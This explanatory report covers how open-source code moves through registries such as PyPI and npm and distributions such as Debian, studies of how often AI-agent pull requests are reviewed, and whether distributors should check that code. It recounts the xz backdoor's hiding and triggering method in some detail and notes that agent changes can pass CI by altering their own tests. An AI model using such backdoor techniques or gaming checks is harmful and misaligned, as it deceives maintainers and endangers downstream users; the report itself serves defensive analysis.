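# Checking AI-Written Code Where Widely Used Software Components Are Distributed

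## How does code travel from its author to the programs that depend on it?

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. Most programs today consist largely of it, because developers seldom write a program from scratch. They combine components, which are pieces of software, such as libraries, that many programs reuse, and add their own code. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) cites a measurement by the firm Synopsys that open-source components make up about 80% of the code in a typical codebase. A component that a program needs is a dependency of that program. Dependencies have their own dependencies, and one that a program needs only because another dependency needs it is called transitive. A developer who asks for one library may therefore receive thirty, most of them written by people the developer has never heard of.

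A component's upstream is the project that develops it, and its maintainers are the people with the right to accept changes or publish releases. Software then reaches users through distributors, which include registries and distributions. A registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, is a service where maintainers upload releases directly and anyone can install them. A distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, is a collection of upstream software that its members select, build and ship. The member who prepares a given component is its packager. At the end of the chain, an integrator, usually a company, builds components into its own product or service.

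AI agents, which plan and carry out code changes themselves, now write a growing share of the code that travels along this chain, and sometimes no person reads it before it ships. It could be checked by the author, by the maintainers who accept it, or later by the people who distribute, package and integrate components. Where best to check it depends largely on what each of them can see while they can still stop a change.

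### Through a registry

Suppose a Python library misreads dates in leap years, and a person or an AI agent writes a twelve-line fix. The author opens a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or refuse. The maintainer sees a diff, which shows the lines removed and added with a little of the surrounding code. The change is smaller and easier to read at this stage than at any later one. Many projects also run automated tests on the proposal. If the maintainer approves the change, they merge it into the project's source code. In many projects one person's approval is enough, and in some a maintainer can merge their own work without anyone else reviewing it.

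Merged code reaches few users until a maintainer makes a release. The source gets a new version number, say 2.4.1 after 2.4.0, and a build turns it into an artifact, the file that users install. The build does little more than pack files together for a plain Python library, but for a C library a compiler translates the source into machine code, which few people can read. A maintainer checking for problems at this stage would be looking at everything merged since 2.4.0, including the leap-year fix.

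The maintainer, or an automated workflow with the maintainer's credentials, then uploads the artifact to PyPI. Nobody at the registry has to approve it. Some of PyPI's recently added upload checks concern format, such as those that reject archives that break the packaging standards or version numbers longer than 128 characters. PyPI also now refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to SecurityWeek's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Boost Supply Chain Security*, so that attackers cannot poison a version that has long been stable. npm, which GitHub runs, has gone further by scanning new packages for malware before anyone can install them. The scans began in July 2026 and typically take about five minutes. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), the package is then released as normal, held for manual review or kept blocked.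 Staff who review a held package start from the finished artifact, long after the discussion of the diff.

An integrator may receive new code without deciding to. Programs usually name their dependencies by a range of versions, and npm by default writes a caret before the version number, as npm explained when introducing its version calculator. In Costa's example, a program that lists the web framework Express as "^4.0.0" will get 4.0.1 or 4.1.0 on a fresh install once those exist. Until recently, an npm package could also run its own scripts during installation, so a new release could execute code on the integrator's machine before anyone had started the program. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that dependencies' scripts would no longer run unless the integrator allows them, and Gooding's *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026) reported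 that this version came out on 8 July 2026.

An integrator can prevent silent updates with a lock file, which records the exact version of every dependency and a hash of its archive. New code then arrives only when someone changes the lock file. A bot often proposes that change, and the developer who approves it sees a new version number and perhaps release notes, but seldom a diff of the component's code. According to SecurityWeek, GitHub's bot, Dependabot, now waits at least three days after a release before proposing it, to give others time to find malware.

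A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the file produces a very different hash, and a good function makes it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. Someone who has the right hash can therefore check that they received the file they expected, but the hash does not show who made it. A digital signature links the file to its producer, who has a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The producer signs the file's hash with the private key, and anyone with the public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. Kalu and Davis argue that signatures matter most once a file leaves the registry, because many organisations install from mirrors, internal caches or removable disks, which the registry's login checks do not cover. Neither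 a hash nor a signature is evidence that the code is good, and anyone who steals the private key can produce valid signatures.

Bad code can spread quickly through a registry. Early in 2026, attackers uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs to language models, using a stolen token, a password-like string that lets its holder publish. The malware collected credentials from the machines installing it. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), a user first reported the malware after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI quarantined it after 2 hours and 32 minutes. By then it had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. By comparing this with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, or some 258,000 over the same period, PyPI's security staff calculated that 40 to 50% of installs were taking the latest version. The attackers bypassed the project's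 release process on GitHub and uploaded directly to PyPI, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, so no maintainer had the chance to refuse the malicious code.

### Through a distribution

Now suppose that Debian, a Linux distribution run by volunteers, already carries the library with the leap-year bug. The packager downloads the source archive of version 2.4.1 and adds a second file with Debian's own changes, such as the instructions for building and installing the library. *Managing Packages*, a chapter of Debian's developer manual, calls for some basic testing before upload, which includes running a checking program named lintian, installing the package, upgrading to it from the old version, and removing it. The packager could also see the fix in a diff against the previous version, mixed in with everything else upstream changed since the last version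 Debian took, but this comparison is optional. The conventional changelog entry for such an upload reads, in full, "New upstream release."

The upload must be signed with a key on one of Debian's two lists of people with upload rights. Since February 2026, a packager can instead push a signed tag (a named marker in a project's version history) and let Debian's servers do the rest, according to Whitton (2026), one of the system's two designers.

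If the component is new to Debian, people review it by hand, and since the start of 2026 a separate team has done this work. Debian's *DFSG NEW Queue* says the team checks whether Debian may legally distribute the package and whether it meets the project's free-software guidelines and packaging policy. Ubuntu is derived from Debian, and its equivalent guide, *NEW review*, lists the purposes as managing package names, checking licences and placing the package in the right part of the archive. Reviewers see both the source archive and a built package, and they note obvious problems. But the archive team's older guide for Debian says "we don't test packages" and holds the maintainer responsible for a bad package. Updates to components that Debian already carries are processed by software without this review, so the leap-year fix can enter the archive without a second person at Debian having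 seen it.

Debian's build machines then compile the source for each type of processor. They don't use the artifact that upstream uploaded to PyPI or, as a rule, anything from the packager's own computer, since only packages from the official build machines may move on toward release, a rule restated in Debian's *bits from the release team* in May 2026. Tampering on upstream's build machine therefore need not reach Debian's users, but tampering with upstream's source archive would.

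The result lands in unstable, the part of Debian where new versions arrive first and whose users serve as the first testers. It stays there for two to ten days, depending on the urgency of the upload, according to Debian Wiki's *Debian Testing*. Twice a day a program named britney works out which packages can move on to testing, the draft of the next stable release. A package stays behind in any of these cases:

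- someone has reported a new release-critical bug in it;
- a build is missing for a processor type that earlier versions supported;
- the move would break packages already in testing;
- automated tests that used to pass now fail.

Since May 2026 the software has also blocked new packages that a second build fails to reproduce. Any user of unstable can stop the change by reporting a serious bug, but has to notice the problem from how the running program behaves.

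Before a stable release, Debian freezes testing and stops packages from moving into it automatically. The rules are much stricter after the release. To change a package in stable, the packager normally sends the release managers a full source diff and explains the reasons for it. The bug must rank as "important" or worse, the fix must already be in unstable, and the change must be minimal. Unlike in the earlier stages, someone other than the packager has to consider a diff before ordinary users receive the code. A leap-year bug might well not qualify, and users of stable would then wait for the next release. Security fixes are handled separately, and the security team must authorise each upload in advance.

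Because of the waiting period, testing gets security fixes more slowly than Debian's other two parts, and the Debian Wiki advises people concerned about security not to prefer it.

### Why registries publish first and distributions select

Holterhoff (2026) traces the difference to registries' origins as open catalogues, where anyone can publish and the first to claim a name gets it (*Modern Software Registries are a Trust Service*). Their scale has kept them open. According to Google's *The Package Analysis Project* (2022), phone app stores can reject a malicious program beforehand, but package repositories had limited resources for thousands of updates a day and had to stay open to all contributors.

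PyPI received more than 3.9 million new files in 2025, or roughly 10,700 a day, though one release often consists of several files (PyPI, 2025). Larson (2026) reported in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* that by June 2026 people were creating more than 900 new projects there every day. PyPI's staff and the outside researchers who help them therefore do most of their work after publication. In 2025 they handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, which is fast for a registry of this size but still slow for a component installed 1,700 times a minute.

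A distribution avoids much of this load by carrying less software. In Debian, for example, a component is added when a member agrees to maintain it, each part of the archive holds one version of a package at a time, and the stable release changes little before the next one.

Most of the selecting, however, happens outside the route that application developers use. urllib3, a Python library for fetching data over the web, passed a billion installs a month in the last quarter of 2025, according to *urllib3 entered the "Billion-a-Month" club in 2025* by Volochii, one of its maintainers. npm serves tens of billions of downloads a week, according to Kalu and Davis, who add that machines start a significant fraction of registry downloads, for example when a company's servers rebuild a program. Such counts therefore overstate the number of people involved, but they do show how much code reaches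 programs with no packager in between. They can't be used to work out the distributions' share, because they leave out whatever users install from Debian's mirrors. A company may also use both routes on one machine, running its service on Debian stable and installing dozens of libraries from PyPI on top of it.

### Four places where bad code can enter

The *written change* is the code as its author produced it. A flaw introduced here is visible in the diff to anyone able to recognise it. The *merge decision* fails when a change that should have been kept out gets into the project's source because a maintainer misjudged it, nobody reviewed it or an intruder bypassed the review. SLSA, a specification for protecting software against tampering on its way to users, lists two such cases. A contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, pushed a change that redirected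 funds to the contractor. A second reviewer could have caught the change. In the other case, an attacker broke into the server that held the source code of the PHP programming language and inserted two malicious changes.

During the *build*, sound source code can produce a bad artifact. Attackers compromised the software company SolarWinds this way, by installing a program on its build platform that inserted malicious behaviour during each build. At *publication*, someone can upload an artifact that the project never meant to release. This happened to LiteLLM and earlier to the software firm Codecov, where the attacker also used leaked credentials.

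The same four places exist for every transitive dependency. A distribution also has its own versions of them, since packagers write changes too and Debian, for example, runs its own builds and archive. An AI agent that only proposes code can do damage only at the written change. If its operator gives it merge rights or a publishing token, it can also do damage at the merge decision or at publication.

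Safeguards at one stage may not protect another. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), added a track for writing, reviewing and managing source code. But a SLSA level is not evidence that the developers followed secure coding practices.

This gap matters most for honest mistakes. When a programmer forgets to check the length of an input and the maintainer merges, builds and publishes the code in good faith, every signature is valid and nobody has stolen anything. A planted flaw may be the same missing check, left out on purpose, and a reviewer cannot tell the intention from the diff. Mistakes occur wherever people or agents are careless, and ordinary tests catch many of them, but someone planting a flaw can study the tests first and choose the least protected of the four places.

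Malware that steals passwords is easier to recognise than a missing check because a scanner can look for the behaviour, but luck still plays a part in catching it. According to Trend Micro, people noticed the malicious code in LiteLLM because the attackers had made a mistake that caused it to start new processes endlessly until the host machine crashed.

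## How much agent-written code reaches open-source projects, and who reviews it?

The protection a maintainer's merge decision gives depends on how many changes arrive and whether anyone reads them. Researchers have tried to measure both, mostly on GitHub, where anyone can read a public project's pull request history.

### Counting agents' contributions

In June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, according to the company's own count. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites this figure in a review of how projects are responding to agents. The count includes pull requests whether or not they were merged, and it doesn't separate widely used libraries from student exercises.

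Researchers who study individual changes mostly rely on AIDev, a public dataset for which Li and colleagues collected 932,791 agent pull requests. At the rate of June 2026, GitHub's agents would open that many in about 40 hours. An agent's pull request can be recognised only if it carries a visible trace of the agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), which uses a sample from AIDev, lists the traces used to identify agents: a branch name that begins with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/", the account of the agent Devin, or a line naming Claude as co-author. If a developer submits an agent's change without such a trace, it counts as human work. This probably happens often, since about one in five contributors in a Linux Foundation survey never mention that they used AI, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest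 open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). Counts of labelled agent work are therefore too low, and the human pull requests that researchers compare them with contain some AI-written code.

The data are also becoming less complete. GitHub's programming interface does not return the list of changed files for exceptionally large pull requests. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, audited a newer version of AIDev and found that the share of pull requests with missing files rose from zero in January 2025 to 66% in March 2026, so they studied only June and July 2025 instead of the whole period. Much of what researchers know in detail about agents' contributions therefore concerns models more than a year old.

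A second way to measure this is to count new packages in registries. Staltz (2026), in *AI Has Taken Over Open Source*, reports that developers created about 40,000 new npm packages a month until January 2026 and about 100,000 a month by May. To leave out fake and abandoned packages, Staltz also counted only new packages with at least 100 downloads a week, which rose from around 3,000 a month in mid-2025 to more than 10,000. Staltz works for Socket, which sells automated package scanning, and argues that such scanning is now the only viable defence.

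The evidence that AI wrote these packages is the em dash, which AI tools use often. The share of new packages with one in the README file, which describes the package to users, rose from about 5% to 30%. The number of such packages rose from roughly 2,000 a month to 30,000, which accounts for a little under half of the total growth. AI may well be behind much of the rest, but the em dashes don't show it, and AI can write the README for code that a person wrote. Staltz also acknowledges that some of the new packages may have deliberately inflated download counts. And a new package with 100 downloads a week is used far less than urllib3, which has a billion installs a month, so the npm figures are little help in measuring changes to components that many programs already use.

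### Who reviews them

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev, all in repositories with at least 100 stars. (A repository stores a project's code, and a star is a GitHub user's bookmark.) Of these pull requests, 20,621 (61.38%) had no recorded review. Among the 12,975 that did, AI agents alone reviewed 7,625, people alone reviewed 1,316, and people and agents both reviewed 4,034 (31%). In total, people took part in the recorded reviews of 5,350 pull requests, about 16% of the full set.

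This seems less alarming when compared with how the same projects treat human authors. Duma and colleagues studied pull requests from both agents and humans in repositories that had both. The table gives each outcome as a share of each group's pull requests.

| | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
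| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared repositories, people took part in reviews about equally often whether an agent or a person had written the change. The missing reviews were concentrated in the other repositories. Subtracting the shared repositories from the total leaves 23,980 agent pull requests, and 74% of them had no recorded review. Many of these may come from projects where one person works through an agent and has no colleague to review the code, though the study did not test this.

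In the shared repositories, 26% of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were commands to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. The remaining comments weren't all careful criticism, because the category that includes remarks about the code also includes "lgtm" (looks good to me) and "thanks". The researchers had tried to separate the two kinds of comment but could not do so consistently.

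Soualhi and Suleiman found a clearer gap between agents and people in a second dataset, MOSAIC-3M, which includes a human comparison group. They looked only at pull requests that a maintainer had merged. Among 2,232 of these from contributors with no formal tie to the project, someone other than the author had reviewed 82.7% of the human-written ones and 63.6% of the agent-written ones, a large difference of 19 percentage points. The paper's headline number, a deficit of 63.7%, is the fall in the odds of review, which are the chance that a pull request is reviewed divided by the chance that it isn't. The odds were about 4.8 to 1 for people and 1.7 to 1 for agents. The exact figure of 63.7% comes from a regression that adjusts for the size of the change, the presence of tests and the popularity of the project.

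Part of the gap may come from how outsiders are identified in the data. Some agents, such as Devin, open pull requests from their own accounts. If a maintainer asks Devin for a change, GitHub may list the author as having no tie to the project, even though the maintainer expected the change and perhaps watched Devin write it. The regression also doesn't adjust for the kind of task, and a maintainer has less reason to discuss a corrected typo than a new feature.

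The two studies disagree most about the human-written changes. Duma and colleagues found that a person took part in 31% of them, while Soualhi and Suleiman found reviews for more than 70%. One study covers only merged changes, which explains some of the gap. The studies' different definitions of a review probably also contribute. Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer had clicked "approve", whereas Soualhi and Suleiman also counted formal review events. A single review rate for open source therefore needs to be quoted with the definition it uses.

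The measured review rate also depends on which agents are in the sample. In Soualhi and Suleiman's AIDev sample, 79% of merged agent pull requests had no comment or review from anyone but the author, compared with 49% in MOSAIC-3M. OpenAI's Codex wrote more than three quarters of the pull requests in the AIDev sample and accounted for 90% of the sample's unreviewed merges.

Soualhi and Suleiman mainly studied a rarer kind of pull request, which changes both a program's code and its deployment files. These made up about 4.5% of the agents' merged work. Most of them changed the files that set which tests a server runs and how it builds the program, so a change could pass its tests because it had altered them. To see whether reviewers were more careful with these pull requests, the researchers paired each one with a pull request that changed only program code, by the same agent and with a similar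 number of files. In AIDev, with 687 pairs, 53.1% of the pull requests that changed both had a formal review, compared with 47.5% of the code-only ones. In MOSAIC-3M, the shares were 36.2% and 52.5%, but with only 80 pairs this difference could be chance. Between 43% and 56% of the agents' pull requests that changed both were merged without any outside comment or review, typically within half an hour, compared with 19% of people's pull requests of the same kind.

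Developers describe themselves as warier of AI-written changes than these records suggest. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, who answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they trusted the AI-written ones less at first, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. When doubts remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, and 19% said they would block a human-written one. However, these answers describe what developers think they do. The paper also cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label made no statistically supported difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

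### When a pull request has no recorded review

A change with an empty review record may still have been reviewed, because a maintainer can read a diff, find nothing to object to and merge it without commenting. Projects with one maintainer normally work this way, and did before agents existed. Duma and colleagues make the same reservation about their own figures.

With agents, review may also happen before the pull request. A developer who works with one typically sees the code in a conversation, asks for corrections and opens the pull request only when satisfied. The review comments stay in a private log on the developer's machine or the vendor's servers. Treude and Baltes warn that studies based on pull requests will misclassify such changes as unreviewed. Their most extreme example is Delta, a tool from the code-editor company Zed that lets developers write, review and merge code inside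 conversations with agents. Zed turned off pull requests for Delta's own code, and by mid-September 2026, 33 people had committed 570 changes to that code, none of which would show up in a dataset like AIDev.

The same problem affects figures from companies. Faros AI, which sells analytics about developers, compared each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use, covering 22,000 developers in total. It reported that in the periods of highest use, 31.3% more pull requests were merged without review and the median time spent in review rose by 441.5%. Treude and Baltes point out that merges without review could rise even if developers read every change, because the reading would have moved to a place where Faros AI doesn't count it.

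A review in a private conversation is less independent than one on a pull request, however, because the developer who prompted the agent is in effect the author of the change. A developer who misunderstood the problem when writing the prompt is likely to misunderstand it again when reading the result, and a malicious one has no reason to object. A second reader guards against both. So some changes with no recorded review did have a human reader, but probably fewer had an independent one.

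Conversely, a recorded review can overstate how carefully code was checked, since a quick "lgtm" counts the same as an hour's work. The project's history is therefore a poor guide to the quality of review for a packager or integrator who receives the finished release, because it may show who approved the code but not whether that person understood it.

### The burden on maintainers

Open-source maintainers questioned for a 2026 Linux Foundation report estimated that about a quarter of the pull requests they receive are "AI slop", a common name for low-quality AI-generated work. The report, *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, was written by Boysel and Lai and sponsored by the software company Red Hat.

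This estimate comes from a survey, not a count of pull requests. According to *Red Hat Funded a Report That Estimates 25% of PRs Are AI* (Rudra, 2026), 234 contributors and maintainers took part, but only 111 of them gave an estimate of slop. The Foundation recruited them through its newsletters, social media and partners such as Red Hat, and this method probably favoured people with strong opinions on the subject. Respondents also had to judge for themselves what counted as slop.

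Maintainers of large projects (more than 50 contributors) reported more trouble on most questions. They put the share of slop at 31%. Of these maintainers, 69% said contributions had increased, compared with 59% of all maintainers, and 64% said reviews now took longer. Burnout was their most common worry at 63%, followed by the quality of contributions at 60%, though with so few respondents a three-point difference means very little. Having more contributors doesn't necessarily make a large project easier to manage, because most contributors don't review and a well-known project attracts more strangers. Hilary Carter (2026), who heads the Foundation's research, describes submissions that look clean at first glance but lack proper tests or don't fit the program's design. These take longer to reject than changes that are obviously broken.

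Fewer than half of respondents said that their project had a policy on AI-assisted contributions. Of the 119 people who answered this question, 35% said that their project had a formal policy permitting such contributions and 10% said that it banned them. Another 23% said that their project planned to write a policy, and 32% said that it had none and no plans for one. About a quarter of projects had no way of checking AI-assisted work.

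Even these figures may overstate how common AI policies are. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hora and Robbes found AI policies in only 118 of the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars. In the survey, 45% of respondents reported a policy of one kind or the other. Projects may have written some of these policies since Hora and Robbes looked, but the survey probably also reached projects that were already paying attention to the problem.

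Repository data support the general complaint, though the effects are smaller than the anecdotes suggest. Rahman and colleagues cite two studies. In the first, Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. In the second, Afroz and colleagues followed 294 repositories and found growing pressure from contributions. One-time contributors got their work merged 18% less often than the researchers estimated they otherwise would have. Maintainers who had become suspicious of strangers may have rejected some careful changes written by hand.

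### Is agent-written code worse?

Even when many agent-written proposals are bad, the code that gets merged may still be good. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones in Python projects with more than 100 stars. The agents' changes introduced bugs at a comparable or slightly lower rate, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

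This is good evidence against the idea that agents' merged code is much worse than people's. It has several limits, though:

- The agents mostly did repetitive, well-defined tasks, where there is less to get wrong.
- Maintainers had already filtered the changes. They merged about 90% of what Codex proposed in these projects but only 38% of what Devin proposed, so in Devin's case the comparison covers a minority of its work.
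- A comparison of this kind can include only bugs that someone has noticed. A subtle security flaw may go unnoticed for years, whoever wrote it.

The data also end on 20 November 2025, before the release of the models that Staltz credits with the surge on npm. Later agents are more capable, so they may make fewer mistakes on tasks of the same difficulty, but developers also give them harder tasks and read less of the output. The 2025 figures can't show which effect is stronger.

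Other studies measure related things. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) looked at 151 repositories whose developers had said they used generative AI, and found no general increase in churn, which is how much code developers rewrite or delete. Rahman and colleagues cite a 47-person experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which participants who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. However, those participants were taking suggestions from a much older tool, so the experiment did not test agents working alone.

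If agents' changes are faulty as often as people's, a project that merges twice as many changes will ship twice as many faults, and its maintainers will have no more time to find them. The case for more checking therefore doesn't depend on agents being worse programmers than people.

### What is known about widely used components

The review studies call their repositories popular or mature, but the threshold is only about 100 stars, which more than 25,000 repositories in the newer version of AIDev meet. Stars show that people found a project interesting, not that other programs depend on it. A demonstration app can have thousands of stars and no dependents, while a small library installed millions of times a week as an indirect dependency may have very few stars. Size, as in the survey's "large projects", is also a poor measure of use, because some of the most heavily used components have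 one or two maintainers. None of these studies follows a merged change into a release on npm or PyPI, so they can't show how much of the agent-written code merged without review ended up in components that many programs need.

The evidence for the best-known projects consists of policies and individual accounts. According to Treude and Baltes, the Linux kernel and LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, ask contributors to mark AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" tag. If contributors comply, the tags will make it possible to count such changes in two projects that a great deal of software depends on. The Rust programming language project, which accepts AI-generated changes only under strict conditions, reported 1,281 open pull requests.

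curl, a tool and library for transferring data that countless programs and devices use, has the most detailed account, but it concerns reports of security flaws rather than code. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 were legitimate, and ended its programme of paying for them, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Axios also quotes an estimate that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, that some now get hundreds at once, and that each can take between two and eight hours. At the lower figure, 200 reports would take one person ten working weeks.

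Zorz quotes Stenberg as saying that by April 2026 the slop had stopped and curl was getting more and more "really good security reports", nearly all of them made with the help of AI.

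## Why put the check with distributors rather than with authors or maintainers?

A change to a widely used component usually has one author, passes one or two maintainers and reaches a great many users. Registries and distributions stand between the maintainers and the users, and there are few of them. The argument for checking code there starts from these numbers. Distributors usually understand the code less well than its authors and maintainers do, and the argument doesn't assume otherwise.

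### The argument for distributors

Anyone with a GitHub account and access to an AI model can be an author, so a rule for authors has to reach people no project has heard of, and it binds only those willing to follow it. Projects also can't easily apply different rules to people and machines. The twelve-line leap-year fix reads the same whether a person or an agent wrote it, and a contributor can hide the agent by leaving out the label. An account's age doesn't show which of them wrote the code, since the account behind the Fedora incident described below had been active in the project's bug tracker since 2016, long before coding agents existed.

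Maintainers are easier to reach than authors, but each component has its own maintainers, with different habits and backlogs, and an attacker can look for the most tired or most trusting among them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program uses thirty components and each project has a 1% chance per year of publishing a bad release that nobody upstream catches. If these chances are independent, the program has a 26% chance of receiving at least one bad release in a year. A distributor that carried all thirty components and caught half of the bad releases would cut that risk to 14% on its own. To get the same reduction upstream, someone would have to persuade all thirty projects to become twice as careful. Real programs often have far more than thirty dependencies, and their developers have no say in how most of those projects work.

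The distributor can also act for everyone at once. When PyPI quarantined LiteLLM, one decision by a small staff stopped downloads worldwide. Similarly, if a distributor reads a release carefully, ten thousand companies can rely on the result, though very few of them would read the release themselves.

Distributors are also further removed from the change. A developer who has spent a week getting an agent to produce a fix wants to see it merged, and a maintainer who has exchanged a dozen messages with a persistent contributor may approve the change just to end the conversation. A packager who opens the finished release has no such history with it. This matters most when the maintainer is the attacker, because the people who could refuse the change upstream may be the ones who planted it.

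All of this supports the claim that distributors could stop a bad release. But they also have to recognise one, and the argument that they can is much weaker.

### The argument against

A distributor sees a change late, bundled with many others and without the discussion about it. Fedora's *anaconda-44.30-1.fc44* (2026), the record of an update to the Fedora installer, is a fair example of what a distributor can still see at that point. A bot named Packit created the update. A changelog gave each change one line, and automated tests failed at first and later passed. Three people then tried the new version and voted for it, commenting "Anaconda is generally functional", "openqa tests pass" and "no regressions noted". Three votes were enough for Fedora's system to send the update to Fedora 44 users.

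These testers did useful work, since an installer that doesn't start is a serious problem, but none of their comments concerns the code. To find out why a line changed, they would have had to read the upstream project's discussion, and the process didn't require that. Most packagers also couldn't do this for everything they handle. Debian has roughly a thousand full members and more than 30,000 source packages, or thirty-odd per member. Someone who looks after thirty components in their spare time can't know each one as well as its maintainers do.

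Many users also bypass the distributors that look most closely. Debian's packagers handle each component individually, but a developer who finds Debian's version too old can install a newer one from PyPI in seconds. Python developers would find PyPI hard to avoid, but its staff can't read everything that arrives there. If Debian became stricter and slower, more developers would probably turn to PyPI, and Debian's extra care would protect fewer of them.

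When a distributor holds back a release, it may also delay a repair that users need. Once a project publishes a security fix, attackers can compare the old version with the new one, find the flaw and use it against everyone who hasn't updated. A three-day hold protects users from malicious releases that somebody exposes within that time, but it also leaves them open for three more days to every flaw that the held releases would have fixed. The hold would clearly have been worth it for LiteLLM, because PyPI quarantined the malware well within three days. But three days could be far too long for a library with a newly published flaw that criminals are already using.

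Holding releases also works partly because some users don't wait. A user who had installed the malicious LiteLLM release was the first to report it. If everybody had waited, discovery would have depended on scanners and on researchers who inspect new releases. A distributor can let security fixes through faster, as Debian does, but that gives attackers an incentive to present their release as a security fix.

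The last objection is about the power this check would give registries. A registry that can refuse a release because it contains malware can also refuse one because a government asks it to, or because it dislikes how the authors work. GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, hosts much of the world's open-source code, runs npm and sells a coding agent. If npm began to judge agent-written releases, the same company would sell a coding agent and decide which agent-written code could reach JavaScript developers through npm. A mistaken refusal, like a correct one, would affect every user of the registry at once. Staff who formally approve releases may also become overcautious if they expect to be blamed for mistakes, regardless of their legal liability.

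A distributor can limit the delays, and to some extent its power, by closely checking only a small number of components and publishing its reasons when it refuses something. Its lack of upstream's knowledge is a more serious objection because it is harder to fix. Whether distributors are a good place for the check therefore depends largely on how many bad releases someone can recognise without that knowledge, for instance from how a program behaves or from a file that shouldn't be there.

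### What each party can see and stop

Distributors are one of five places where somebody could intervene. The table includes the AI developer (the company that makes the model) and the code host (a service such as GitHub where projects keep their source code).

| | Can see | Can stop | Will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | The user's instructions and the agent's steps, when the model runs on its servers | The agent's session, or the customer's access | Work by other companies' models and by models that people run themselves |
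| Code host | Accounts and their activity across all the projects it hosts | An account or a repository | Activity on other hosts, and most errors in the code |
| Upstream | The diff, its purpose and the discussion | A merge or a release | The same contributor's conduct in other projects, and sabotage by its own maintainers |
| Distributor | Releases of many components, and users' reports about them | A release, for everyone who uses that route | The reasons for a change, and users who install by another route |
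| Integrator | How its own product uses the component | Adoption in its own product | Trouble in parts of the component that it never tests |

The AI developer can see the code first and sometimes has the best evidence of intent. A missing length check could be an honest mistake, but an instruction to leave it out would show that the omission was deliberate. However, some capable models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they are used for. A malicious user would have good reason to choose one of these models.

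A code host can notice that one account has approached five unrelated projects in a month, which none of the five would see from its own pull requests. It can then suspend the account everywhere on its service. This is a good way to catch suspicious behaviour, but it won't catch mistakes in a careful contributor's code.

A change is easiest to stop upstream, because nobody has built or installed anything yet and the author is there to answer questions. An integrator knows things that nobody earlier in the chain does. For example, a company may know that its product never uses the library's date functions, so it can ignore the leap-year bug. But if it refuses a change, it protects only its own customers, and most companies have no one to read the hundreds of components that came in as transitive dependencies.

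Two real incidents, one before coding agents were common and one involving an agent, give some idea of how distributors do in practice.

### The xz backdoor of 2024

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files, and its library, liblzma, is present on nearly every Linux system. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, unpaid and mostly alone. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful patches. The following spring, accounts with no visible history in the project complained on its mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed for another maintainer. By early 2023 Jia Tan was merging changes, and published a release for the first time that March. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

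In February 2024 Jia Tan added files that looked like sample data for testing the compression program but contained hidden machine code. Nothing in the repository ran that code. The script that extracted it existed only in the release archive of version 5.6.0, which is the file that packagers download. A person who read every change in the repository would have found unreadable test files and no sign of what they were for.

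Release archives for C projects routinely contain files that the repository lacks, so packagers had an innocent explanation for the mismatch. These projects often generate their build scripts with special tools and include the results in the archive so that users don't need the tools. Jia Tan hid the malicious lines in an altered copy of one of these standard scripts.

When somebody built the library, the script continued only on Linux machines with 64-bit Intel or AMD processors, and only if the build was producing a Debian package or an RPM, the format Fedora uses. A programmer who compiled xz by hand would normally have got a clean library, while the distributions' build machines produced the backdoored one. Rebuilding from source protects Debian's users from tampering on upstream's build machine, but in this case it activated the attack.

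The target was the SSH server, the program through which administrators log in to remote machines. The backdoor let whoever held the attacker's private key run commands on the machine without logging in. The OpenSSH project's own version of the server doesn't use liblzma. But Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had patched the server to notify systemd, which starts a machine's services, when it was ready. The patch made the server load another library, which in turn loaded liblzma.

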